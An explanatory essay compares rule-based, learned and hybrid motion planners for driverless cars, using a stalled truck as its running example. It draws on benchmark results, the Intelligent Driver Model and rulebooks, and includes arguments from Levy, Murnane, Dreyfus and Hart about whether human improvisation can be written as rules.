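# Rule-based planning and human improvisation in driverless cars, and how liability affects the choice between them

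## How a driverless car plans, and what counts as improvising

A driverless car is a road vehicle driven entirely by an automated driving system, the hardware and software that steer, brake and watch the road within stated conditions. No human driver is responsible for these tasks. Robotaxi companies already carry passengers this way in American cities. Waymo had covered more than 200 million driverless miles by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

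Most of those miles are routine. People handle the unusual ones by improvising, which here means acting sensibly where they have no ready rule or where the rule gives the wrong answer. People disagree about whether a car can do as well when engineers have specified its behaviour in advance, and about whether its maker would want it to, since the maker has to test the car and answer for it in court.

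A simple example illustrates most of the dispute. A truck has broken down on a street with one lane each way and a solid centre line that drivers may not ordinarily cross. A driverless car comes up behind it. The car can wait, ask a remote human for help, or cross the line and go round. A human driver would probably wait a few seconds, realise the truck isn't going to move, check for oncoming traffic and pass.

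### From sensors to steering

In *Transitioning from Rule-Based to ML-Powered Motion Planning*, Hu (2025) gives the traditional order of work at Motional, a developer of driverless cars, as sensors, perception, tracking, prediction, planning, and control of the steering and brakes. The car's response to the stalled truck involves every stage.

A driverless car first senses its surroundings. Waymo's cars combine lidar, which measures three-dimensional shape with laser light; cameras, which pick up the colour of a traffic light or the words on a sign; and radar, which measures speed and works through rain and fog. A detailed stored map shows what should be on that street. Perception software identifies objects from these signals and represents the truck as a large box in the car's own lane. Tracking the box from one instant to the next gives its speed, in this case zero.

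Prediction estimates what everything nearby will do over the next few seconds. The truck becomes difficult at this step because a truck at a red light also has a speed of zero. A simple forecast, which assumes that every object keeps its present speed and direction, is correct for both trucks over that time but doesn't help tell them apart.

The planner then computes where the car will go next and how fast. It outputs a trajectory, a list of positions for the car to occupy over the coming seconds. Control software converts the trajectory into steering, acceleration and braking, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

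Hu objects that each stage passes on only the information engineers chose to include, and that small errors grow along the way. Suppose the truck's hazard lights are flashing and its driver is standing in the road with a phone. If the perception stage passes on only boxes and speeds, even the best planner cannot detect that the truck has broken down. Behaviour that looks like bad judgement to a bystander may result from a detail left out several stages earlier.

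Newer designs combine the stages. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model that takes in the sensor data, predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. Engineers can train all of it together. The model still produces an explicit list of objects and road features along the way, partly so that other software can check the result.

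### Rules, training and mixtures of the two

A rule-based planner follows rules, formulas and priorities that engineers wrote. One of the simplest is the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard in research, which follows the centre of the lane and keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. PDM-Closed, which builds on it and performs better, generates fifteen candidate trajectories by combining five target speeds (from 20% to 100% of the speed limit) with three positions in the lane (the centre, and one metre to either side). It simulates each trajectory, scores it for compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort, and chooses the one with the best score. If it predicts a collision within two seconds, it brakes.

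Learned planners get their behaviour from training. Some imitate recorded human driving, and others learn by trial and error in simulation, with rewards for safe progress. In Hu's version, a neural network proposes a limited set of trajectories, a conventional optimiser adds more, and a second network ranks them for safety, comfort and likeness to human driving. Training determines how readily the car crosses a centre line, so there is no written rule for an engineer to look up. "End-to-end" systems take this approach furthest, using a single network to turn camera images into driving commands.

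Hybrid planners combine learned proposals with written rules that score, limit or override them. Waymo runs one: a separate layer on board checks every trajectory from the learned driver against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that fail. (Waymo describes this layer as itself AI-based, so even the checking is not purely a matter of written rules.)

A research system shows the mechanism in more detail. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, took proposals from PDM-Closed and from a planner built on a learned model, threw out any that would lead to an at-fault collision within two seconds, and scored the survivors roughly like this:

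score = collision × drivable area × direction × progress × quality

Every factor lies between 0 and 1. "Direction" drops from 1 to 0.5 to 0 as the car drives a longer stretch against traffic, and "progress" is lower for trajectories that leave the car standing. "Quality" averages time to a possible collision, progress and comfort, with weights of 7, 5 and 2. Because the factors are multiplied, a trajectory that scores 0 for direction scores 0 overall. If no proposal passes the collision check, the car brakes hard in a straight line. When the researchers removed the collision check, at-fault collisions over 1,118 simulated scenarios rose from 16 to 40.

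These labels overlap. Le Large and colleagues note that most learned planners in the research literature already use rules to pick or refine the final trajectory. The 2026 survey *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* sorts planners by the role of learning in them, and its categories include direct learning of a driving policy, learning that assists a classical planner, and hybrids. Companies also disagree about the right mixture. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems brings risks.

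### Limits, stops and help from a distance

Three terms describe what surrounds the planner. Their usual definitions come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, an engineers' association that writes standards for the industry.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions a system is designed to drive in, including the roads, weather, speeds and time of day. One system might cover only freeways in slow traffic and fair weather. A city robotaxi behind a stalled truck is still inside its domain, because its engineers planned for that street, weather and speed. Narrowing the domain can reduce the number of surprises, but many remain.

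A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that a driverless car is designed to reach when it cannot or should not continue the trip. The car may pull out of traffic or stop in its lane. Waiting behind the truck is still ordinary driving, because the car has not ended its trip, but the people stuck behind it may be held up just as much in either case.

In remote assistance, a human elsewhere gives the car advice or information when it meets a situation it cannot manage, but the car still does all the driving. If the distant human steers and brakes, that is remote driving. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops at unannounced roadworks and a remote assistant supplies a new path around them. In another, the assistant looks through the car's cameras and identifies an object in the lane as an empty bag. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that the regulator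 first proposed its own definition of a remote assistant, then aligned it with SAE International's after companies objected.

Remote assistants do much of the improvising that matters if the safety engineer Koopman is right, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, that current robotaxis have a combined computer-and-human driver. For the combination to work, the car has to recognise that it needs help, which is hard because machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. A car that confidently mistakes the truck for part of a queue, for example, won't ask for help. When the car does ask, the assistant has to understand the scene, have the time and authority to resolve it, and get the answer right.

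### Three kinds of improvisation

A driver who crosses the centre line to pass the truck breaks a written rule but still respects its purpose, which is to prevent head-on collisions. If the view is clear and the oncoming lane is empty, passing slowly adds little risk of a collision, while staying put blocks the street. The driver needs to know what the rule is for and judge whether breaking it is safe here.

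A driverless car also has to respond to ad hoc authority and informal signals. SAE International gives the examples of a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a particular stop sign, and a motorist who flashes headlamps to invite another to overtake. Neither person counts as driving the automated car, so the system has to interpret the signal itself. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes the rolling road block, in which a California patrol car weaves slowly across every lane of a freeway with its lights on to hold traffic back from a hazard. Hogan had never heard of the practice before encountering one, but slowed down and stayed behind anyway. No posted sign covers this, and the driver is deferring to someone with the standing to change the rules temporarily. Much of the difficulty lies in telling who has that standing, since a stranger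 can also wave a car through a red light. Waymo's November 2026 recall, a formal notice of a safety defect with a software fix, concerned intersections under manual control, among other things.

Improvising can also mean reasoning about an object or event the driver has never met. Waymo's example is a vehicle on fire ahead. The lane beside it may be physically clear, so a planner that checks only for free space would drive through, while a sensible person would turn round. Waymo uses a vision-language model, trained on images and text, to supply that kind of judgement as a hint. The model also helps with a police officer's hand signals. It is too slow to control the car from moment to moment, so a faster system does the driving.

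Situations are often new because they combine familiar things in an unusual way. Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. The car should stop at the fixed sign and go once the way is clear. At the worker's sign, it should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any decent set of training data will include people, poles and stop signs, but the correct behaviour depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground.

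According to Koopman, people cope with such moments partly because they understand the world well enough to extrapolate, and partly because they notice that something feels wrong and slow down to give themselves time. Slowing down when uncertain looks easier to build into a machine than that understanding, but it only helps if the machine can detect its own uncertainty.

The kinds overlap on a real street. Put a police officer beside the truck, waving cars round it, and crossing the line becomes obedience.

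### What each planner would do about the truck

The simplest rule-based planner treats the truck as the vehicle ahead, stops at a safe distance and stays there for as long as the truck does. PDM-Closed can shift a metre sideways, which is enough to squeeze past a badly parked car but rarely enough to clear a truck. Engineers could add a rule for passing that has the car slowly cross into the oncoming lane if the vehicle ahead has not moved for thirty seconds, there is no queue in front of it and the oncoming lane is empty for a sufficient distance. They would then have to specify what distance is sufficient, what the car should do just before the top of a hill, and what it should do if the truck's indicator starts to blink when the car is halfway past. The central disagreement about rules is whether such a list can ever be complete.

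A learned planner would do whatever its training made likely. It may well propose passing a stalled vehicle if its training included many examples of people doing so, but it may wait if the examples came mostly from queues at traffic lights. If it has learned to pass too readily, it may pull out round a queue.

In a hybrid planner, the learned part can propose crossing a solid line to get around an obstruction, but the car can do so only if engineers included an exception for obstructions in the rule against crossing. If the ban is absolute, the car has to wait or request help.

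The closest published test is interPlan, a simulation benchmark that Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues introduced in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024). Ten of its eighty scenarios require the car to overtake a parked vehicle through the oncoming lane. A planner scores 0 out of 100 for a scenario if it gets stuck or causes a collision. Four of the five learned planners averaged 0 and the fifth got 8. Of the three rule-based planners, two got 0 and PDM-Closed got 9. In the newer tests by Le Large and colleagues, PDM-Closed again scored 9, while the hybrids, including Mosaic, did better but still poorly, at about 27.

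These figures are limited evidence, because ten scenarios is a small sample and the planners are research software that no company has put on the road in this form. The simulator may also be part of the problem. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), which built its own test from interPlan, left out scenarios dominated by stopped objects to avoid stress-testing the simulator's limitations.

The benchmark's usual scoring penalises driving against traffic. Hallgarten and colleagues had to switch that penalty off for the overtaking scenarios, because a correct pass would have triggered it. Mosaic's internal scoring has a similar penalty, so a hybrid planner can propose the right manoeuvre and then mark it down for breaking the rule.

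### Predictable to whom

Le Large and colleagues call rule-based planners predictable, meaning that an engineer who knows the rules and the inputs can work out in advance what the car will do. But Hu reports that as rules pile up, they conflict and interact in ways nobody foresaw, so a very large rule set can surprise even the people who wrote it.

Other road users don't know the rules a driverless car follows. They predict what it will do by assuming that it will drive more or less as other drivers do, and by reading small cues such as a drift towards the lane marking before a merge. Hogan calls driving a social behaviour for this reason. A car that always waits behind a stalled truck is perfectly predictable to its engineers, but the driver behind expects it to go round, and may pull out to pass just as a remote assistant tells the car to go. A planner that has learned human habits may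 be easy for other drivers to predict but hard for its engineers to vouch for in advance. With a hybrid, engineers can at least foresee some of what the car will refuse to do.

SAE International classes people riding in a driverless car as passengers, meaning they have no role in operating it. When no human drives, injury claims shift towards the manufacturer.

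## The case that written rules can cover driving

Engineers who favour written rules need only believe that a modest number of general rules, ranked by importance and applied to a wide enough choice of manoeuvres, will lead a car to a sensible action almost every time. They don't have to believe that anyone can list every situation it will meet. Sometimes the sensible action breaks a traffic rule, and on this view engineers can write rules for those cases too. If they are right, a driverless car could go round the stalled truck, and its maker could explain beforehand when it would and wouldn't do so.

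### A formula for keeping a distance

A written rule can be a single equation. Traffic physicists devised the Intelligent Driver Model in 2000 to reproduce jams on German freeways. It takes a car's speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the rate at which that gap is closing, and gives an acceleration. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, write it as follows, with one minor term set to zero:

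acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²]

s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

- v is the car's speed, and v₀ is its target speed on an empty road.
- s is the gap to the vehicle ahead, bumper to bumper, and Δv is the speed at which the car is closing on that vehicle.
- s* is the gap the car ought to have at that moment.
- s₀ is the gap in standing traffic, and T is the time gap behind a moving vehicle.
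- a is the car's maximum acceleration, and b is a comfortable rate of braking.
- δ sets how sharply the acceleration tapers off as the car approaches v₀.

On an open road, the last term in the first line is almost zero and the car speeds up towards v₀. When the gap is much smaller than s*, the last term dominates and the car brakes.

Take a car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h), 40 metres behind the stalled truck, on a street where v₀ is 50 km/h. Treiber and colleagues use T = 1.6 seconds, a = 0.73 m/s², b = 1.67 m/s² and δ = 4. Suppose that s₀ is 2 metres. The truck isn't moving, so Δv is also 10 m/s, and s* comes to 2 + 16 + 45.3, or about 63 metres. The real gap is only 40, so the result is

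0.73 × [1 − 0.27 − 2.50] ≈ −1.3 m/s²

This is gentle braking, and about right. Steady braking at 1.25 m/s² would bring the car to rest just as it reached the truck.

The equation also handles emergencies. If the car could stop in time by braking at half the comfortable rate, the braking term is roughly a quarter of the comfortable rate, and the car does more of its braking later. If the car would need twice the comfortable rate, the term is four times the comfortable rate, more than it needs. Treiber and colleagues say this overreaction is why their simulated cars never collided.

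An engineer can measure every quantity in the formula, and anyone with a calculator can check what the car will do. But the formula has no term for how long the truck has been standing or for what is in the next lane. When v = 0 and s = s₀, the acceleration is zero, so the car stops two metres behind the truck and stays there.

### Choosing among fifteen candidates

The Intelligent Driver Model controls only speed. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) built a planner around it called PDM-Closed, which chooses among the fifteen candidate trajectories mentioned earlier.

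PDM-Closed first searches the map for a sequence of lanes that leads to the destination and takes the centre line of those lanes as its path. It forecasts the next eight seconds by assuming every vehicle and pedestrian keeps its current speed and direction. Then it runs the Intelligent Driver Model once for each of the fifteen combinations of target speed and lane position. Dauner and colleagues had tried a single target speed and found any one value made the car too aggressive in some scenes or too slow in others.

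Next, the planner simulates each candidate for four seconds. A real car can't follow a planned path exactly, so the simulation works out where the steering controller and the car's own motion would take it. The planner then scores the simulated path. Its scoring closely follows the researchers' benchmark, where an at-fault collision, leaving the drivable area, driving against traffic or failing to make progress usually brings the total to zero. The rest of the score depends on time to a possible collision, progress, speed and comfort. The planner chooses the highest-scoring candidate, with the emergency brake as its fallback.

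The planner involves no learning, and its performance does not depend entirely on any one part. On common scenarios the full planner scored 92 out of 100. It scored 89 without the sideways options, 88 without the range of speeds, and 86 without the forecast.

Behind the stalled truck, though, all fifteen manoeuvres that PDM-Closed can choose from are ways of stopping, so even a good scoring rule can't select anything else.

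### Ranking the rules

If passing is on the list, the planner has to weigh obeying a solid line against getting past a blockage, and it is hard to tell from a table of weights and penalties which takes priority. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed ranking the rules explicitly. They worked at nuTonomy, a developer of driverless cars, and used the method there.

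Here, a rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a number. Zero means full compliance, and higher numbers mean worse violations. An outcome covers the movements of the car and of everyone around it. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if x does worse on a rule only when it does better on a more important one. Formally, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), some higher-ranked rule r′ must have r′(x) < r′(y). If engineers rank all the rules in a single line, the planner compares two outcomes on the top rule and moves down only when they tie, as in alphabetical order.

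The numbers matter because the method has no forbidden outcomes, and the car must still act when every option is bad. A speed-limit rule that scores compliance as 0 and any violation as 1 is little help once the car has to exceed the limit, so Censi and colleagues suggest counting the seconds spent above it. For a crash with a person, they suggest measuring the energy the car transfers to the body, so that a car that can't avoid the crash at least slows down as much as possible.

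One of their examples, in which a car faces an obstacle in its lane, fits the stalled truck well. Suppose the oncoming lane is empty. The figures are invented, and the most important rule comes first.

| Rule | Wait behind the truck | Pass 0.4 m from the truck | Pass 1 m from the truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision (impact speed, m/s) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blockage (1 if the way stays blocked) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
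| Clearance (metres short of 1 m) | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Lane keeping (seconds over the line) | 0 | 5 | 6 |

All three options score the same on collision. Waiting is eliminated at the second row and the tight pass at the third, so the car crosses the solid line and gives the truck a full metre, even though this option breaks the lane-keeping rule the most.

If a car is approaching in the oncoming lane, both ways of passing get a large number in the top row, so waiting becomes the best option. A planner that repeats the comparison many times a second will therefore wait for a gap and then go, roughly as a human driver does, without a special procedure for trucks.

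The order of the rules determines what the car does. Swapping the bottom two makes it choose the tight pass, because that pass spends a second less over the line. Censi and colleagues tested the same two orderings on their own planner, with a stationary vehicle in the way. When lane keeping ranked higher, the car squeezed past inside its lane. When clearance ranked higher, it crossed the boundary to leave more room. In the table, moving lane keeping above blockage would make the car wait behind the truck indefinitely.

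So rules can express at least some rule-breaking, which removes the crudest complaint against them. But as written, the ranking would also send the car round the last vehicle in a queue at a red light, because that vehicle blocks the way too. The blockage rule has to count only things that aren't about to move, and the ranking can't determine which those are. Perception and prediction have to tell a breakdown from a queue before the ranking applies.

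Engineers can also refine a rulebook in stages, which is useful to a company that has to explain its cars' behavior. They can leave some priorities open at first, then add priorities, merge rules of equal rank or add new rules at the bottom. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these changes can reverse a strict preference that the earlier rulebook had fixed. A company could therefore write one international rulebook and refine it for Boston or Singapore without disturbing the safety rules at the top. It could also learn some details from data, such as how much clearance local drivers leave. The guarantee does not cover adding a rule anywhere above the bottom.

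At the time, nuTonomy's production code held about 15 rules for a limited operating domain. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups, down to a rule against scaring farm animals. They were selling the approach, and nobody had written the other 185 or so rules. Still, 200 rules is manageable, and far fewer than most people would guess for all of driving.

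The method can also make ugly priorities explicit. In one experiment, two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards a car that was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could not stop in time. When all collisions ranked equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit more slowly. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those that others caused, it stayed in its lane and hit at a higher speed. Censi and colleagues say this captures Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model of blame in traffic. They think public regulation, not engineers, should set priorities of this kind. A learned planner might contain the same preference, but nobody could find it by reading a list of rules.

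### Ordinary driving in simulation

The best early evidence that simple rules can produce good driving came from nuPlan, a public dataset and simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. In its closed-loop tests, the planner drives a simulated car for 15 seconds, and each decision changes what the car faces next. Open-loop tests only compare the planner's intended path with the path a human took. Dauner and colleagues assembled Val14, a set of 1,118 closed-loop scenarios of 14 common types.

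When the other simulated vehicles reacted to the car, PDM-Closed scored 92 and the plain Intelligent Driver Model scored 77. The best of the established learned planners scored 72, and two others scored 55 and 50. Many researchers had justified their work on learned planners by saying that rules generalise badly, but most of them had never tested their planners against a simple rule-based one.

Dauner and colleagues found that a network can predict a human driver's path well and still drive badly, which helps to explain the gap. They trained a small network to predict the path and gave it no information about other traffic. It got the top open-loop score, 86, but only 54 when it had to drive, because small errors accumulated until the car left the road.

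The same team won the 2023 nuPlan competition, ahead of 24 others, with a hybrid planner that combined rules with a learned part. The learned part adjusted only the portion of the trajectory more than two seconds ahead, which the simulator's controller ignored, so the car drove exactly as PDM-Closed would have. When the researchers let the learned part adjust the whole trajectory, the driving score fell from 92 to 58.

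These scores make rules look better than they are. The simulator gives the planner a detailed map and perfect knowledge of where everything is. The other vehicles, when they react at all, also follow the Intelligent Driver Model and stay in their lanes. PDM-Closed also chooses its trajectories with nearly the same formula that the benchmark uses to grade them, which is a large advantage over a planner trained to copy people. Replaying the human driver's recorded route scored only 80 in the reactive test, lower than PDM-Closed, yet few people would conclude that PDM-Closed drives better than a person. Still, the result shows that the planner needs no learning for ordinary lane-following when perception is good.

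### Rare cases, then and now

Hallgarten and colleagues, one of whom had helped design PDM-Closed, doubted that the score of 92 proved much more than this. Their 2024 benchmark, interPlan, made nuPlan scenes harder by adding cones, crashed cars, parked vehicles, pedestrians stepping out near bus stops, or a destination that required changing lanes. They tested every planner without adapting it to the new scenes.

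PDM-Closed fell to 42, the Intelligent Driver Model scored 31, and the two best learned planners scored 25. The rule-based planners still came out ahead, but they handled some scenarios badly. In the thirty lane-change scenarios, PDM-Closed never reached the lane it needed but still scored 62 because it drove smoothly and hit nothing. Every rule-based planner scored 0 at accident sites, where the crashed cars overlapped in a way that is rare in recorded data and a planner had to infer that they would not move.

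In the overtaking tests, PDM-Closed completed one pass out of ten, the one with no oncoming traffic. One learned planner also got past the parked car in that scenario, but only because it failed to follow a curve in the lane and happened to drift around the car.

More caution did not solve the problem either. When pedestrians stepped out, PDM-Closed scored 48, compared with 66 for the plain Intelligent Driver Model, because it evaluates its candidate speeds over only the next two seconds. In one scenario it swerved past the pedestrians at speed when it should have stopped.

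These scores are now out of date, and it is more useful to ask why PDM-Closed did badly. Its rules might have been wrong, its forecasts might have been poor, or it might never have had a good option to choose. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) tested the last two explanations in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*. They gave the true future movements of the nearest road users to four planners that combine prediction with planning. On interPlan, all four scored lower than they had with their own flawed forecasts, and one dropped from 37 to 25. Forecasts do matter, since PDM-Closed fell from 92 to 40 on Val14 without any, but more accurate forecasts were not what these four planners needed.

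Distelzweig and colleagues kept PDM-Closed's scoring and added candidates that moved smoothly into other lanes along the route. With 60 candidates, the interPlan score rose from 42 to 64, while the Val14 score fell by less than a point. Sixty candidates of the original kind scored only 43, so the gain came from variety. When learned planners supplied the fifteen candidates instead, most did far worse than PDM-Closed's own. These results make a fairly strong case that the written scoring rules were adequate and the original candidates had too little variety. To pass the stalled truck, however, the car needs to use a lane that runs the other way.

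In *RAD-LAD*, Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) trace PDM-Closed's failures on rare cases to particular design choices, above all that it fixes its paths at the start and never evaluates another lane. Their rule-based planner, RAD, searches the map again at every step. It includes the centre lines of neighbouring lanes, even those that carry oncoming traffic, and rewards trajectories that end nearer the destination. It also has what is very nearly a written rule for passing a stalled truck. When it detects a blockage, it reduces the penalties for driving against traffic and for leaving the drivable area, so that a short, safe deviation can score highest.

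RAD scored 72 on interPlan. LAD, which the same team built on a small language model, scored 40. Combining them gave 74, two points more than the rules alone. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that much of what benchmarks label as hard is a geometry problem that a planner able to change lanes can solve.

Learned planning has also had success. *SAH-Drive* (Fan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) paired PDM-Closed with a learned trajectory generator and switched between them according to how each was scoring. The combined system scored 64 on interPlan. In the overtaking scenarios it scored 78, compared with 9 for PDM-Closed and the roughly 27 that Le Large and colleagues later reported for Mosaic. The learned part drove about 7% of the time at an ordinary intersection and 43% in an overtaking scene. On its own, the learned part scored 62 overall, while the rule-based part scored 40, so learning supplied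 nearly all of the improvement.

Even SAH-Drive grades its learned trajectories with PDM-Closed's written scoring function, so the learned part proposes options and the choice among them is made by rule. The line between learned and rule-based planners can be blurry in other ways too. Fan and colleagues list Diffusion-ES, another planner in the comparison, as a learned planner with a score of 57, but Distelzweig and colleagues found that it reaches 57 only when it starts from PDM-Closed's candidates, and scores 35 without them.

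| Planner | Year of test | Kind | interPlan score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 2024 | Rule-based | 31 |
| Best learned planners in the first test | 2024 | Learned | 25 |
| PDM-Closed | 2024 | Rule-based | 42 |
| PDM-Closed with more varied candidates | 2025 | Rule-based | 64 |
| SAH-Drive | 2025 | Hybrid | 64 |
| LAD | 2026 | Learned | 40 |
| RAD | 2026 | Rule-based, with some recorded manoeuvres | 72 |
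| RAD-LAD | 2026 | Hybrid | 74 |

The highest of these scores, 74, dates from March 2026. The team extracted some of RAD's candidate manoeuvres, such as swerves and bypasses, from recorded human driving, so the table does not show a win for pure rules. The comparison with LAD also favours RAD, because RAD's scoring follows the benchmark's own formula. The scenes are few, and even the newer long-tail test in *World Models as Adversaries* has only ten base scenes in eight variations each.

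Ghosh and colleagues expect that better rules probably can't handle cases that depend on social norms, on what might be hidden from view, or on a right of way that drivers have to negotiate. InterPlan contains few such cases, and it includes no police officers and no one waving.

### Rules that nobody included

A planner also follows only the rules people give it, and even basic ones can be missing. Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) wrote automatic checks for 34 traffic signs in *TrafficSignBench* and placed the signs on real street layouts from Moscow. In some scenes, the shortest route to the destination uses a prohibited road, but a longer route is legal. Standard planners, including the Intelligent Driver Model, obeyed the sign and reached the destination in only 2.9% to 9.0% of cases.

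This is unsurprising for the Intelligent Driver Model, whose formula has no term for a no-entry sign. But several of the planners were learned, and learning to drive well in general hadn't taught them to obey particular signs either. Smirnova and colleagues then added explicit rules to the planners, such as braking hard before a stop line, and collected the successful drives. After training on those drives, one learned planner's score rose from 5.9% to 72.3%. Writing the rules down first may still be the quickest way to get a learned planner to respect signs.

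### Cases nobody foresaw

The main objection is that someone has to think of a case before anyone can rank it. RAD's provision for blocked lanes appeared two years after interPlan had shown planners stuck behind parked cars. RAD's designers knew what the test would contain, but a driverless car on a real street gets no such warning. Similarly, few engineers in Boston would have thought of the rule about farm animals before something went wrong on a country road.

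Defenders of rules have a good answer to the simple objection that nobody can write a rule for every situation: a rulebook ranks outcomes, so it doesn't need a separate entry for each situation. A rule against hitting solid objects covers a sofa or an escaped horse in the road, even if nobody foresaw either, as long as the car detects that something solid is there. A complete ranking also settles every conflict between two rules, so nobody has to consider each of the 19,900 possible pairs in a set of 200 rules.

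An order of priorities that looks sensible in general can still give an absurd answer in a particular situation, and engineers might discover this only when a car acts on it. But they can then see which priority was responsible and change it.

The objection is stronger when applied to the choice of what the rules measure. If no rule measures heat or smoke, using the empty lane to drive close past the burning vehicle described earlier breaks no rule, and the ranking puts that option first. An officer's raised hand also has no effect unless a rule mentions officers. Engineers can add rules for both, but they have to foresee which features matter. The list of features should grow much more slowly than the list of situations, because the same few features recur in many combinations. Whether it ever stops growing is an open question, which the estimate of 200 rules doesn't answer.

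A safe stop can cover situations that the general rules miss. A car that finds no acceptable option can brake, pull over if possible and ask for help. PDM-Closed's emergency brake is a basic version of this, and the minimal risk condition is a fuller one. At city speeds a stationary car seldom hurts anyone, and a planner that stops when it can't handle a situation is much safer than one that guesses.

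The weakness of this fallback is its trigger, since PDM-Closed makes its emergency stop when it forecasts a collision within two seconds. If the rules give the lane beside the fire a good score, nothing triggers a stop, so the fallback fails in the very cases where nobody realised the rules were missing something. A further rule could make the car slow down whenever its perception is uncertain, but that rule would fail when the perception system is overconfident, a problem Koopman describes.

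It is also dangerous to stop in some places, such as on a railway crossing, and disruptive in others, such as the entrance to a fire station. Behind the truck, the safe stop just means waiting, which better rules were supposed to improve on. A safe stop protects the people nearby much better than it keeps the street moving. This hardly matters if the rules cover nearly everything, because the car will rarely need to stop this way, but a fleet that falls back on safe stops every day will leave many drivers stuck behind stationary cars.

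## The case that human improvisation cannot be written down as rules

Critics of hand-written rules expect a rule-based fleet to fall back on safe stops far too often. They argue that human drivers rely on knowledge they can't put into words. They also argue that traffic rules have purposes and exceptions that no list captures, that people settle who goes first by glances and small movements, and that new situations keep arising however long engineers work. If all these claims are true, written rules will always leave out something a human driver would use. Some of the claims are much stronger than others, and a few are also objections to learned planners.

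### Knowledge that drivers cannot state

In 2004 two economists, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, chose the left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of work that people would keep doing. *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* (Levy and Murnane, 2005) explains that a computer can replace a person at a task only if the relevant information comes in a form it can use and someone can write rules for processing it. A truck driver turning left relies on the sights and sounds of the street and the feel of the brake pedal and steering wheel, which are hard to represent in a computer. Even with all that information, the driver couldn't explain how they use it to decide to go, a difficulty Levy and Murnane describe with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's line, "We can know more than we can tell."

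Levy and Murnane's idea of rules included not only hand-written rules but also "inductive rules", equations whose values come from past cases, such as neural networks. They thought the left turn was beyond both kinds. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, quote the 2004 book's claim that "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" for the turn, then note that Google announced its self-driving Toyota Priuses in October 2010. Those cars had a person behind the wheel, but robotaxis now make the turn in ordinary service without one.

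The argument mistakenly inferred limits on what engineers can build from limits on what drivers can explain, but engineers don't have to copy drivers' thinking. Suppose a car must travel 12 metres to clear the oncoming lane and accelerates from rest at 2 m/s². It needs √(2 × 12 / 2), or about 3.5 seconds. With a two-second margin and traffic approaching at 15 m/s, the nearest oncoming car must be at least 5.5 × 15, or a little over 80 metres, away. Drivers don't do this calculation, but a driverless car can, using a lidar that measures the distance better than any driver can.

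The formula still leaves out the pedestrian who is about to step onto the crossing on the far side and the oncoming driver who slows down to let the car through. People recognize both situations without being able to say how, so unstated knowledge matters most in the parts of the decision that the formula doesn't cover.

In *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, Dreyfus (2004) describes more fully how people stop relying on rules as they become skilled. A novice driver who has learned to shift to second gear when the speedometer reaches 10 stalls when the car is heavily loaded or on a hill. With practice, the driver shifts by the sound of the engine, which no list of features describes adequately. A competent driver notices so many possibly relevant details that choosing among them becomes exhausting, and faces more kinds of situations than anyone can name. An expert coming off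 a freeway too fast lifts a foot from the accelerator and brakes by the right amount without comparing alternatives.

As evidence, Dreyfus describes an experiment in which Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, added up numbers read aloud at about one a second while playing chess at five seconds a move. Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This is good evidence that skilled play needs little conscious calculation, but it does not show that calculation can't produce skilled play, because chess programs that search millions of positions have beaten the best human players since the 1990s.

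People who build learned planners may even find Dreyfus's account encouraging. He says that with experience, the brain gradually divides broad classes of situations into finer ones, each with its own response. Training a network on many examples does something similar. Dreyfus thinks people also need emotional involvement, including remorse over mistakes, to get beyond competence, but nothing in the performance of driving software suggests that machines need it.

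Dreyfus's model also fits routine driving better than improvisation. Expert intuition comes from long experience of similar cases, and he accepts that experts calculate when they face an unfamiliar situation. A taxi driver who has passed hundreds of stopped trucks goes round the next one by intuition, but probably has to think when meeting a burning vehicle for the first time.

### Exceptions that no list captures

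Legal philosophers were arguing about the limits of written rules long before driverless cars. In 1958 H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a motor car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart traces the difficulty to language, arguing that general words can guide people only so far and that events don't come labelled as instances of a rule. He called this feature of rules their open texture.

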